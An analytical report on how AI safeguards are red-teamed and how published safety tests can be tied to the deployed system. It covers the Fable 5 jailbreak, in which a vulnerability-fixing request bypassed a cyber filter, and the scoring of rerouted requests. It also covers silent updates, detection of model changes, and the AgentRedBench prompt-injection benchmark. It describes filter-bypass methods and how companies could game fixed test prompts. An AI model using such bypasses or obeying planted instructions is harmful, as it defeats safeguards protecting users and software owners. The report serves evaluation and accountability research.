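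Selective publication can mislead even if every published sentence is true. Suppose a system has an even chance of surviving any one team's attacks. A company that hires four teams then has a 94% chance of getting at least one clean result to publish. Readers can interpret "no universal jailbreak found" only if they know how many teams tried, for how long and with what access. OpenAI gives some of this information for GPT-5.6. It says that four private firms tested the safeguards for more than a month and that it dealt with all their findings before launch, but it doesn't say how many findings there were or how serious they were.

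Some of the secrecy is sensible. The published account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards summarises a longer internal report and leaves out details that could help attackers. OpenAI's leadership used the full report to decide that the safeguards were good enough for release. Outsiders have to judge that decision from the summary, and can't check whether OpenAI also left out anything merely embarrassing.

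Paying outside testers is less worrying than it may seem, because good red-teamers are expensive and few could work for months without pay. Google DeepMind's arrangement is more troubling because the public would have no way to know if a paid tester thought a report played down a problem. As of 2025, the company did not name the outside testers it paid, and its own staff rated the severity of their findings and wrote the reports.

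Control of access may matter most in the long run. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Only selected US organisations could use the model. The institute could still test it later, but too late for its findings to change the safeguards before launch. Meanwhile, the US programme has grown. Rozen and Godoy's *What we know about US stress tests of Google, xAI and Microsoft* reports that those three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving CAISI access to unreleased models.

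A tester that needs a company's invitation has a reason to soften its criticism. There is little sign that the UK institute has done so, since it has said publicly that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The greater risk is that a company could stop inviting a tester whose findings it disliked, and the public might never learn why.

Claims that a company has fixed a problem deserve more caution than reports that testers found one, because a fix may stop only the exact attack the testers reported. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times. The institute then tried to check whether the final version worked, but a configuration problem prevented it from finding out.

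## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after what it described as thousands of hours of red-teaming by its own staff, governments and private firms. Three days later, it took the model offline for every customer, after researchers at Amazon had got past the model's cybersecurity filter and the US government had responded with export controls. The model returned on 1 July with a stricter filter.

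### A weaker model as a safeguard

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of vetted organisations that defend important software. Everyone else got Fable 5. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy its abilities into a competing model, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic reported at launch that this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

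Unlike a refusal, which is meant to give the user nothing, rerouting is meant to limit the user to what the weaker model could provide. The protection therefore depends on how much less capable that model is. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives results for ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning browser flaws into working attacks. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached an average of 10.75 of the 16 milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 5.56.

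Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that, with flagged requests rerouted, Fable 5 would perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Anthropic also reported at launch that Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tests when the filters were set to block flagged requests instead. But nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests.

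Anthropic also published some results from people who tried to jailbreak Fable 5. A bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red teams had found none for long tasks either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner sent single requests for help with planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

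### How Amazon's finding reached the government

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials.

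It is unclear why Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback, but Amazon may have acted on its own initiative.

Accounts conflict over what happened the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. That evening Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

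### What weaker models could reproduce

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and calls the vulnerabilities minor and previously known. Requests like this are hard to filter because defenders make them every day, but attackers can also use the answers to find a program's weaknesses.

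Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration.

This is good evidence that the disputed answers gave an attacker little that was not already available. The argument is stronger because a working filter would have sent Amazon's requests to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards had intervened, the researchers would have ended up with much the same information.

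But the comparison covers only the answers in Amazon's report, and the technique might have obtained more. A filter that misses a request to fix easy flaws might also miss a request to fix flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos-class models, but its posts do not describe a test on code with such flaws.

Anthropic could test this by collecting vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 does not, then using Amazon's technique on Fable 5. If Fable 5 revealed none of 30, the technique would probably work on fewer than 10% of such vulnerabilities. If it revealed several, the fact that weaker models succeeded on Amazon's examples would no longer be much of a defence.

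Anthropic also did not publish how many attempts the weaker models needed or how many false alarms they raised. A model that lists fifty suspected flaws, one of them real, is much less useful to an attacker than a model that lists only the real one. The flaws were already known, so some models' training data may have included descriptions of them.

Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, is the only outside expert who has publicly discussed Amazon's report in any detail. She largely agreed with Anthropic, which had given her a copy, and told Axios that the researchers had asked questions "normal defenders would ask". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, Freifeld reported for Reuters, though most had presumably not seen the report.

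The exploit demonstration is harder to classify. In early July Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cyber filter should block. Anthropic classes developing exploits as high-risk, and the filter is supposed to stop it. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is classed as low-risk, and the filter blocks many such requests only as a safety margin. Anthropic described everything Amazon obtained as routine defensive work. That may be right, since a short demonstration can be far from a usable attack, but outsiders would need to see the code to judge.

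### The government's view

The government never published a technical case for the restrictions. Lutnick's letter did not explain why they were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes. Freifeld reports, though, that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models.

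Officials also rejected Anthropic's argument about weaker models and said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. One told Axios that the administration did not consider other models national security threats because they did not reach the level set by Mythos. On this view, the main danger is the model behind the filter. Someone had found a gap within about two days of release, and the next person might use it to get more out of the model. That concern remains even though GPT-5.5 could reproduce Amazon's examples.

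A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before release and approved it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, defended the decision before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" and not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If this is accurate, the government's own testers considered the filter strong even though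 Amazon had bypassed it. They may still have considered the remaining risk too high for a model this capable.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had already asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether the department had tested those models to the same standard. Good answers would settle much of the dispute. On the published evidence, Anthropic is probably right that Amazon's examples were minor, but nobody has shown publicly how far the technique could have gone.

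### A proposed scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic's July post also includes a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It adds up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily an attacker could learn the technique

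The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the first score is zero, the others don't count and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same answer today would score zero because every scanner detects it.

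Amazon's finding would probably score at or near zero too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is sound. Comparing a jailbreak with what other models already allow is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it makes one company's score depend on other companies' safeguards. Once a rival releases a model that helps with some attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 no longer counts as serious, even if Fable 5's filter was supposed to prevent it. A company's filter could therefore fail often without any of those failures being scored as serious.

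The scale would also have favoured Anthropic in the dispute that prompted it. Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which should make it harder to bias towards one company, though all four named companies sell access to AI models.

### The fix and its limits

To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The company published no figure for reworded versions of the technique, which an attacker would try next. FAR.AI tested the repaired Fable 5 in July and found no universal jailbreak, but it did not look for narrow bypasses like Amazon's.

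The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how much more often, so customers could not weigh the interruptions against the benefit. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

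### What the private tests may have missed

The red-teaming results Anthropic published at launch mostly concerned universal jailbreaks and obvious attacks. The company had also weighted the filter's training data towards long tasks the model does by itself, because it considered those the main route to widespread abuse. Amazon's technique was narrow and looked like ordinary code maintenance. The partner that found no compliance had tested other kinds of request, so its result could be correct without showing that the model was vulnerable to Amazon's technique.

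It is also possible that one of Anthropic's private testers reported a similar weakness and the company judged it acceptable. Anthropic disclosed that its testers had found no universal jailbreaks, but not how many narrow ones they had found. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether Anthropic had overlooked the weakness, in which case it needed better tests, or had knowingly accepted it, in which case it needed to defend that decision.

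Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks, so it could presumably have searched for other people using Amazon's technique between 9 and 12 June. Its posts about the incident do not report such a search. Finding no one would have supported Anthropic's case for leaving the model online, while finding a cluster of suspicious accounts would have supported the government's case against doing so.

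### Which model answered?

Rerouting also makes benchmark scores ambiguous. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests. The filter reroutes 90 of them to Opus 4.8, which gives harmful help with 27. Fable 5 answers the other ten itself and gives harmful help with two. The attack success rate depends on how the tester counts the rerouted requests:

| Treatment of rerouted requests | Attack success rate | What it measures |
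|---|---|---|
| Count as refusals | 2 of 100, or 2% | How often the user gets harmful help from Fable 5 |
| Judge whatever answer arrives | 29 of 100, or 29% | How often the user gets harmful help from either model |
| Leave out | 2 of 10, or 20% | How Fable 5 handles requests that pass the filter |

All three figures are correct. The second is closest to what a customer experiences, but it counts help from Opus 4.8 as equal to help from Fable 5, even though the safeguard exists because the two differ. Benchmarks such as HarmBench can't measure that difference because they score a model's willingness, not its competence.

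The same system also behaves differently depending on how testers access it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that Anthropic's own apps reroute flagged requests automatically, while the API refuses them unless the developer turns the fallback on. Claude Code, the company's coding tool, records the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. A tester who saves only the answers can therefore attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

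The way a capability test counts refusals can greatly change a model's score. On a graduate-level science test run by Vals AI, a benchmarking company, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions. The same change lowered its score on the company's overall index by only 0.22 points, so a broad average can hide a filter that blocks many questions in one subject.

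Refusals can also make a model look harder to jailbreak than it is. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 through an API and counted empty replies as safe. Across two kinds of attack, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 only 56.1%. The TAP attack, which uses another model to rewrite requests, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. Among answered attempts, the rates were almost equal, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

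So Fable 5's advantage against TAP came almost entirely from answering less often. That is still protection if a filter reliably withholds the answers, but it does not show that the model resists better when it does answer. Even the comparison of answered attempts is imperfect, because the two models did not answer the same ones. Against a simpler persuasion attack, Fable 5 kept a clear lead among answered attempts, with a success rate for the attack of 0.7% versus 3.1% for the other model.

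The 30-day retention rule, which helps Anthropic catch jailbreaks, created a different problem for testers who keep their prompts secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because its private questions would have stayed on Anthropic's servers. As a result, the public did not get an independent result from that evaluation.

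At launch, Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's help with AI research, as Fortune (2026) reported. After researchers and developers complained, it replaced the hidden limit with a visible switch to an Opus model, and it updated the system card on 11 June. Anyone who tested Fable 5 on AI research on 9 or 10 June could not have known that a safeguard was affecting their results, and could have mistaken a limited answer for the best the model could do.

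## Whether a published test can be tied to the system now being served

Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research lasted about two days. A change that a company makes after release without public disclosure could mislead testers for much longer. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a silent update if it materially affects the behaviour users see. The company might retrain the model, rewrite its system prompt, adjust a filter or send some requests to a different model, while keeping the same product name.

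In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually likely to agree with its users. OpenAI rolled the update back within four days and called the model GPT-4o throughout. As Ristea and Mavroudis point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), researchers who had tested the model a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

### What a chain of custody requires

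In court, a chain of custody is the record showing that a piece of evidence is the same item the police collected. Abraham and Bucknall apply the idea to safety tests. To use a published test as evidence about a system in use, an outsider needs three things:

1. The evaluation names the exact snapshot that the company tested.
2. Developers can call the same snapshot through the API.
3. Outsiders have some way to confirm that the two match.

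Abraham and Bucknall looked for these links in their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026 with evidence mostly from around May. It covers nine developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts (AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate). It has 29 questions for developers, which also cover topics such as changelogs and how much notice customers get before a model is retired, and four separate questions for hosts.

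One person did all the scoring, using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access. That person recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. The team searched for counterexamples where every company scored zero on a question.

The audit could catch a score that the evidence didn't support, but a second person scoring from scratch might have found different evidence or read a question differently. That makes the totals less reliable than the zeros. OpenAI came first with 23 of 37 points and Cohere second with 22, but the two questions about chat apps didn't apply to Cohere. As a share of the points available to it, Cohere scored 62.9% and OpenAI 62.2%.

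The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean that a company served a different model from the one it tested.

### Plenty of safety figures, one named snapshot

| What the company provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety figures | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to call one fixed snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general name points to | 2 of 9 |
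| A safety evaluation that names the snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served system matches the tested one | 0 of 9 |
| The snapshot that the chat app is running | 0 of 7 |

Six of the nine developers document new safety evaluations for major releases, and six publish comparisons between versions, but they don't connect the results to the systems customers use.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the snapshot it tested, and it does so only partly. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, and each of its recent model names refers to a fixed version. However, some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest result across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Reporting the highest result is sensible for estimating the worst case, but those figures may not describe the released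 model.

Even customers who request a named snapshot have to take Anthropic's word that they are getting it. APIs typically return a model name with each answer, but the company supplies that name. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that lets outsiders check the weights, system prompt and filters behind each answer.

Eight of the nine developers keep a changelog, but only two flag changes relevant to safety, so a company could loosen or tighten a filter without leaving any public record. None of the nine ties its usage policy to a particular model version.

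For chat apps, a family name such as "GPT-5" didn't count as disclosure, because it can cover many model snapshots. This standard is strict but fair, because uncertainty about which snapshot was in use also affected Wang and colleagues' comparison of chatbots with APIs.

### GPT-5 and "deepseek-chat"

GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the scorecard. OpenAI published a 40-page system card with safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking". Those names refer to deployments that change over time. Developers can call a dated snapshot, "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't identify which snapshot was tested.

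The date in that name matches GPT-5's launch, so a tester could reasonably guess that the snapshot is close to what OpenAI evaluated. Worse results than the card reports could still mean that OpenAI's figures were wrong, that the two tests differed in method, or that the models were different. The third is a serious possibility, given the changes that Kirgis and colleagues found in "gpt-5-chat-latest".

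The name "deepseek-chat" is an alias, which a company can point to one snapshot today and another tomorrow. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the models behind it:

| From | Model behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 |
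| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus |
| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 |
| By 24 April 2026 | V4-Flash |

In the first 19 months, the model changed about every nine weeks on average. A benchmark that ran from 20 to 30 September 2025 would have tested three models and could have reported them as one.

DeepSeek announced these updates, so anyone who knows the date of a test can look up which model was tested, at least to the nearest day. Without a date, a score for "deepseek-chat" could belong to any of 11 models. A tester also can't repeat an old result under that name, which DeepSeek scheduled for retirement on 24 July 2026.

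DeepSeek's newer names work the same way. It upgraded the model behind "deepseek-v4-flash" on 31 July, then retired that model in September and sent requests for it to V4.1 Flash. On 17 October it upgraded "deepseek-flash" too. But in the October entry, DeepSeek also disclosed that its website and app had moved to V4.1-Flash-1017. A few months earlier, Abraham and Bucknall had found no company that made this kind of disclosure about its chat apps.

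### When the version name stays the same

Using a model name that includes a date may solve less of the alias problem than it appears to. OpenAI's older API returned each answer with a short code, called a system fingerprint, that was supposed to identify the setup that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 of these codes between March and May 2026 by sending the same prompt from the same account under six model names, with fixed settings.

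The dated GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163 different codes. The most stable model name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37, and its most common code appeared in only 18.8% of answers. A code can change because of different hardware or serving software, so the 163 codes don't show that OpenAI was running 163 versions of GPT-4.1. A tester who treated every new code as a new model would raise frequent false alarms. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes cover.

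The codes were still of some use in matching a name to a version. The general name "gpt-4o" shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's account of which version the name pointed to. But OpenAI has now marked the field containing the codes as deprecated, and its newer API leaves it out.

A forum post from June 2026, *the name is not the model*, gives a more worrying example. It sent 100 harmful requests to "gemini-3.1-pro-preview" by two routes at the same time: Google's own API and OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other hosts. The system prompt encouraged the model to comply. Eleven language models graded the answers, and the median share they rated harmful was 57% through OpenRouter and 12% through Google.

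Two routes within OpenRouter reported the same dated version, but one complied with about 27% of requests and the other with only a few percent. Compliance under that dated name also fell over 12 days, from 57% in the first two measurements to 35%, 39% and 19% in the next three.

With 100 prompts, a fall from 57% to 19% is far too large to be chance. Part of the fall could come from the scoring. These five figures count answers containing an explicit tag that marks acceptance, so they could miss some harmful answers if the format changed. OpenRouter may also have moved traffic between hosts. The post covers one model, one forwarding service and an unusual system prompt, so it is evidence that such gaps can occur, but not that they are common.

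*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, covers similar ground with a review of 13 providers: seven developers and six hosts. None had public documentation that completed the chain of custody. The paper also reports four small tests of deployed systems, which looked at:

- answers that steer the user somewhere safer without refusing
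- DeepSeek V3 on different endpoints
- different languages within one deployment
- the same prompts, at settings meant to give repeatable answers, over 30 days

Behaviour could vary with the type of response, the host, the language and the date. The DeepSeek V3 test is especially useful because the weights are public, so every host could in principle run an identical copy. A difference between hosts might come from compression, a filter, a hidden instruction or a different version of the model, since "V3" could mean the December 2024 release or the March 2025 update. The researchers could not cleanly attribute any difference to a cause, because nothing public ties the deployments to a particular tested model.

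### Detecting a change from the answers alone

Outsiders can't inspect a closed system, but they can save its answers and compare them with later ones. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two batches of data come from the same source. The tester chooses a fixed set of prompts, collects about ten answers to each, and later collects the same number again with the same settings. The tester needs several answers per prompt because a model can word its answer differently each time even when the system hasn't changed.

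The test then compares the similarity of answers within each batch to the similarity between batches:

D = s(old, old) + s(new, new) − 2 × s(old, new)

Here s(old, old) is the average similarity of two old answers to the same prompt, and the other terms work the same way. Gao and colleagues measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same character or the same token, a short piece of text that a model processes as a unit. Suppose two old answers match in 20 of 50 token positions on average, and so do two new ones. If an old answer and a new one also match in 20 on average, D is zero. If they match in 17, D is 20 + 20 − 34, or 6.

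The tester checks whether a D of 6 could be due to chance by shuffling the "old" and "new" labels many times and recalculating D after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a D of 6 or more, the two batches probably came from different systems.

The first batch of answers can come from published weights or from the same API at an earlier date. Gao and colleagues used published weights to check 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that no host learned of the work before publication. The hosts have probably changed their systems since, so the 11 failures don't show whether the same companies' endpoints would fail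 today.

Closed models have no public weights to compare against, so a tester can compare an API only with its own past answers, as *From Models to Services* (2026) notes. This can reveal a change since the first batch of answers, but it can't establish that the first batch came from the snapshot in the system card. Somebody also has to collect that batch in time. If a benchmark team saved ten answers to each of 25 harmless prompts on the day of its test, later readers could easily check whether the score might be out of date.

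A model may have changed even when a test detects no change. With ten answers per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models, so it would typically miss such a change nearly a quarter of the time. Newer methods are more sensitive or cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect as little as one step of extra training, using the probabilities that some APIs return for possible next words.

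*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model using only the text of its answers. The method looks for prompts on which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two next words, because even a tiny change in the model can then change which word it produces. This costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

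Frequent testing also creates false alarms. If a tester runs an independent test every day for 30 days and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is about 79%. To keep the monthly risk at about 5%, the tester would have to treat a daily result as a change only if it would occur by chance less than about once in 600 tests. Small changes would then be harder to detect unless the tester collected more answers each day.

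### Why the test can't identify the cause

A company might compress a model to save money, watermark its text or train it further, and Gao and colleagues found that all three can increase D. A new system prompt could do the same. D measures only how much the answers changed, so its size is little help in telling which of these caused the change.

A detected change also doesn't have to involve safety. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code, then tested it by asking it to continue passages from Wikipedia, and the test still detected the training. An outsider who saw only that result would know that an old safety score might no longer apply, but not whether the model had become safer, more dangerous or just better at programming.

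A test can also miss a major change in safeguards. Anthropic's stricter cyber filter for Fable 5 would presumably not have affected Wikipedia passages, so a test built on them would have found no change. To detect such changes, testers have to include harmful requests among their fixed prompts. Sending those requests every week may get the account suspended, which would also change the results.

Testers can sometimes narrow down the cause by changing one setting. For example, *the name is not the model* reports that Google's API complied with 3 of 100 requests with its adjustable filters switched off, compared with 4 of 80 with the default settings. The filters were therefore probably not the reason for Google's low rate. The paper had no way to separate the remaining explanations, which included different weights and a hidden instruction.

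On 13 November 2026, DeepSeek gave developers an optional safety check that reviews both the request and the answer, which makes it easier to find out why test results change. A tester could run the same harmful requests with the check off and on, then repeat both runs a month later. If only the results with the check on had changed, the check would be the likely cause. If both had changed, the cause would more likely be the model or something else the two runs share. DeepSeek describes the option as basic risk control, so it may be weaker than the protection in its own app.

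A company that recognised the tester's prompts could also defeat this kind of test deliberately, by making the new system answer those prompts as the old one did while changing how it answers others. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest disguising the tests as ordinary traffic, with varied accounts and locations.

### Content hashes and signed answers

Replicate, one of the seven hosts in the scorecard, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from the deployment's files. Changing the files produces a different hash, and older versions remain callable. An evaluator can therefore publish the hash with a result, and someone else can later use it to call the same version.

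Abraham and Bucknall found no equivalent at any other company. They therefore argue that the link between tests and deployed systems is missing mostly because of what companies choose to expose, not because of a technical limit. Together AI is a smaller example. It was the only host to state the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which shows how far it has compressed the weights. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq does not state the precision it uses.

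The argument is convincing for a single packaged model. A company with a closed model could publish a hash too, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. In a large chat service, however, filters, routing and instructions may sit outside the package and change without affecting its hash, so the company would have to include those parts as well. Customers would also have to trust that the server runs the files with the published hash.

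Secure hardware could remove much of the need to trust the company. The chip would sign each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and configuration, and outsiders could check the signature without seeing either. Ristea and Mavroudis think this would expose both routine and deliberately concealed changes, provided the company sets it up honestly. The method would need suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and the company's cooperation.

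Mathematical proofs that a particular model produced an answer are further from practical use. *From Models to Services* describes one system that handles models of up to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chat models, and takes up to 15 minutes per proof.

Hashes and signatures would also change with every update, however trivial. If a large service updated part of its system daily, an outsider would soon have a long list of new codes without knowing which updates mattered.

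### Deciding which changes companies should disclose

Laws and codes of practice often require companies to act after a "material" or "substantial" change, without saying how large a change has to be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
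| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the available tools | Disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger would fill the largest gap in current rules, which focus on the model's weights. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 would have activated it even if the weights hadn't changed. But outsiders can't see most components, so the rule would depend on companies reporting their own changes. Drift tests could catch some unreported changes, but not those that affect only requests the tests don't include.

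Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and somebody would have to decide which behaviours matter and how much change is too much. The baseline is just as important. Suppose a full evaluation is due when the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by five percentage points, and a company makes four updates that each lower it by three. If the company compares each version with the one before, it never reaches the threshold, although the rate falls by 12 points in total. It would reach the threshold at the second update if it compared each version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

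Companies could also tune their systems to the fixed prompts and let behaviour change on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but expect this only to reduce the problem. The triggers also work poorly for downloadable models, which anyone can modify, and don't address terms of service that restrict benchmarking.

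Another drawback of the capability trigger is that it treats an improvement in refusals like a decline. A company that discovers a serious jailbreak may need to strengthen its safeguards within a day, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent. If a large change in refusals always required a full evaluation before release, the rule could delay such urgent fixes. Companies could instead be allowed to deploy the fixes at once and complete the evaluation afterwards, but customers would meanwhile be using a system that nobody had fully tested.

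## What would make third-party measurement reliable

If companies disclosed every important update, outsiders would know when an old test no longer applied, but someone would still have to run a new one. The tester would need a sound method, permission to attack the product, and enough independence to publish results unfavorable to the company.

### A protocol for testing deployed safeguards

Most of the problems that weakened earlier tests have a practical remedy:

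| Step | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Name the surface, model version, date, account type and settings | People repeated CCDH's API results as results for ChatGPT |
| Send the same prompts to the app and the API at the same time | The gap between the two changes with the model and the subject |
| Record which layer refused and which model answered | Rerouting can give Fable 5 three different success rates from one run |
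| Keep some prompts secret | Developers can train on public ones |
| Add skilled people who adapt their attacks | FAR.AI's fixed scripts found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute found several |
| Repeat the test on dates chosen in advance | GPT-5's behaviour through the API reversed within two months |

Outsiders will struggle most to record which layer produced a refusal, because in a chat app a filter's refusal may look the same as the model's. Companies could return a short code that identifies the layer. The code would also show attackers which layer to work on next, so a company might reasonably limit it to registered testers. Without a code, testers should record the layer as "unknown" instead of guessing.

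Choosing the test dates in advance stops a tester from picking a week that suits their argument. The tester shouldn't share the dates with the companies, which could tighten their filters for the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also suggests registering the questions, metrics and success criteria before the test, so that nobody can redefine success after seeing the results.

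### Secret prompts run by the maintainers

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, June 2026) shows one way to keep prompts secret and still score many models. It tests whether text planted in an email, calendar invitation or customer record can hijack an AI agent that reads it while working for a user. In each of 215 scenarios across 24 business tools, a language model writes fresh attack text and gets up to five attempts. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash.

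The code is public, but the official scenarios are not. Official scores are available only through the maintainers, who return the overall success rate without the individual results. Each version of the scenarios stays fixed, so scores on the same version can be compared over time.

This makes it much harder to train on the test, but the maintainers still have to send the prompts to each company's API, where the company could store them. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest adding canaries, distinctive text that can reveal whether a model trained on the test.

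Maintainers could also replace half of the prompts in each round. Results on the retained prompts would show whether the system had changed, and comparing them with results on the new prompts could reveal training on the retained ones.

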